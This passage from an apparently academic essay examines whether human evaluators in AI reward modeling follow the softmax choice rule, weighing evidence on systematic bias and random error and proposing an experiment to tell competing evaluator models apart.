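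These tests pool votes over people and prompts, so they can't show whether individual evaluators follow the softmax rule. The loops could arise because people who all follow the rule perfectly have opposed tastes, or because people with the same tastes pay uneven attention. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* come from the same people, but 75 pairs are too few to reveal the shape of a curve.

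### Mistakes that repeat

Some of the clearest evidence against random error comes from people playing a video game, not from people rating AI outputs. Laidlaw and Dragan, in their 2022 work on the Boltzmann policy distribution, studied players of the cooperative game Overcooked, who fell short of the best play in systematic ways. The ordinary softmax rule treats each move as independent of the player's earlier moves. If two routes round a counter are equally good, the rule predicts the left one with a probability of one half, even if the player has already taken it ten times. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential to whole ways of playing, so an observer who has seen a player go left ten times expects that player to go left again.

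An evaluator who always favours confident answers has a systematic bias, like the player who always turns left. Averaging that evaluator's judgements over more pairs reduces random error but not the bias, so the reward model learns the preference for confidence as part of an answer's value.

### The case for keeping the rule

Defenders of the softmax rule can accept most of this and still use it. They see it as a convention for turning comparisons into scores, not a description of what happens in an evaluator's mind, and they judge it by whether the scores are useful.

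Horter and colleagues lower β for judgements that probably reflect a cognitive bias, which only makes sense if β is a way to weight judgements and not part of a description of how people choose. Their β depends on which response the person chose. Suppose the unbiased response is worth 1 more than the biased one, and β is 1 if the person picks the unbiased response and 0 if they pick the biased one. The formula then gives a probability of 0.731 for picking the unbiased response and 0.5 for picking the biased one. These add up to more than 1, so they can't be the probabilities of a person's choices. In tests with simulated labels that favoured the biased response three times in four, the method made the trained models less likely to prefer biased responses.

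Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues gave defenders of the softmax rule more general support in 2022. In simulations and a study with real users, they found that fitting β to human data for each type of feedback produced better learned rewards than using a default value. This held even when people had systematic biases that the rule doesn't represent. Overestimating people's rationality was especially harmful.

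A fitted β can absorb a bias by giving each choice less weight, but it can't correct the bias's direction. Suppose a bias always shifts an evaluator's log-odds by 1 towards the longer answer, and the true gap is always 1. The evaluator picks the better answer 88.1% of the time when it is longer and 50% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the average accuracy is 69.0%, which gives β = 0.80. Whatever the value of β, the developer still concludes that the two answers are equally good whenever the shorter one is better.

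Random error can even help us infer what a person values. In simulations for the 2021 paper *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that an irrational person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one. If three options are worth 0, 1 and 2, always picking the best reveals only which one that is, whereas picking them with probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 reveals how far apart their values are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if we know only that the average loss of a person who is still learning shrinks towards zero, we can find out which option is best but not how much the others are worth. We can recover those values if the person applies the softmax rule to estimates that improve over time.

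These results support the softmax rule less than they seem to. The errors are informative only if the developer knows how they depend on value, which is in dispute. Wrongly assuming the softmax rule also did great harm in the same simulations.

Accurate predictions don't show that the assumptions hold, either. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a logistic formula with about a dozen features, predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people who were not in its training data. This may be close to the best possible or well below it. People repeated only 73.9% of their strong preferences, which means the highest achievable accuracy could be anywhere from 73.9% to 84.6%, depending on how the noise varies from pair to pair. It would be 84.6% if people chose the same answer with a fixed probability of 0.846 each time, since they would then also repeat 73.9% of their choices.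 Many curves other than the logistic would predict about as well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want to replace noisy choice with richer models of bounded rationality, in which errors follow from people's limited time, memory and computation. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar had already built such a model in *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021). It allows for biased beliefs and has separate penalties for the complexity of a person's decisions, of their picture of the world and of how they update it. Each penalty measures departure from a default, and Ziebart's maximum-entropy method is the special case with only the penalty on decisions. A richer model can therefore keep the exponential and add the parts of the process that come before the final choice.

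Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that such a model would describe evaluators better, but the defenders correctly point out that we couldn't fit it to anonymous pairwise votes. We can't even use those votes to separate the three quantities in Xing's formula. Fitting a richer model would require more detailed data, which would also show how much the simple rule gets wrong.

### An experiment to separate the views

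The most informative experiment would use the same evaluators throughout and vary one condition at a time. The researchers would plant errors of known seriousness in the answers, so that they know how much the answers differ in value. Each evaluator would judge the same pairs again on different days, with the order of the answers switched, and would also choose among three answers at once.

To vary the stakes without the problem of a fixed bonus, the researchers could make evaluators use the answers, for example to complete a paid task. In some rounds, each evaluator would have a 10% chance of receiving the answer they chose, and in others a 20% chance. A more harmful error would then cost the evaluator more, and doubling the probability would double what every difference between the answers is worth to them.

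Researchers could vary prior beliefs by putting a star next to one answer and truthfully telling raters how often starred answers are better. *LLMAdBench* (2026) is a partial precedent, because its annotators judged the same pairs of AI responses with and without a label that identified advertising. Their average preferences were highly reproducible, with a correlation of about 0.97 between random halves of the data. But we can learn little about individuals from this, because their noise cancels out in the average.

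Suppose starred answers are better 60% of the time, and that at low stakes an evaluator picks the starred answer 87.3% of the time when it is better and 48.2% of the time when it is worse. The log-odds of picking the starred answer are then 0.93, which reflects a leaning towards the star, plus 1 when that answer is better or minus 1 when it is worse, which reflects the difference in value. Several kinds of evaluator would behave this way at low stakes, but they would respond differently from one another if the stakes doubled.

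| Evaluator | Picks the star when better | Picks the star when worse | Leaning | Effect of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally inattentive, expects starred answers to be better | 92.7% | 18.8% | 0.54 | 2 |
| Entropy price, fixed habit of picking stars | 94.9% | 25.5% | 0.93 | 2 |
| Entropy price, even default, values the star itself | 97.9% | 46.3% | 1.85 | 2 |
| Noise that doesn't respond to stakes | 87.3% | 48.2% | 0.93 | 1 |

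If evaluators respond slowly to incentives, as people did in the laboratory, the effect of value will rise by less than the table shows. The leaning toward starred answers would still shrink for the rationally inattentive evaluator, stay the same for the one with the habit and grow for the one who values the star. Another check is to tell evaluators that starred answers are better only half the time, which should remove the leaning in the first row and not change it in the others.

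Repeated pairs would show how much of the randomness lies within each evaluator and how much is disagreement between them. Researchers could also use them to test the product rule for one person at a time. Some of the three-answer sets would include a paraphrase of one answer, to test IIA without mixing different tastes. Recording response times would help interpret even splits. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing found that the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A quick, even split between two answers would therefore suggest that people hadn't looked, while a slow one would suggest that the answers were close.

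A few hundred choices in each condition should be enough to tell the rows of the table apart. The experiment couldn't realistically distinguish Gumbel from normal noise, because that would still take thousands of choices.
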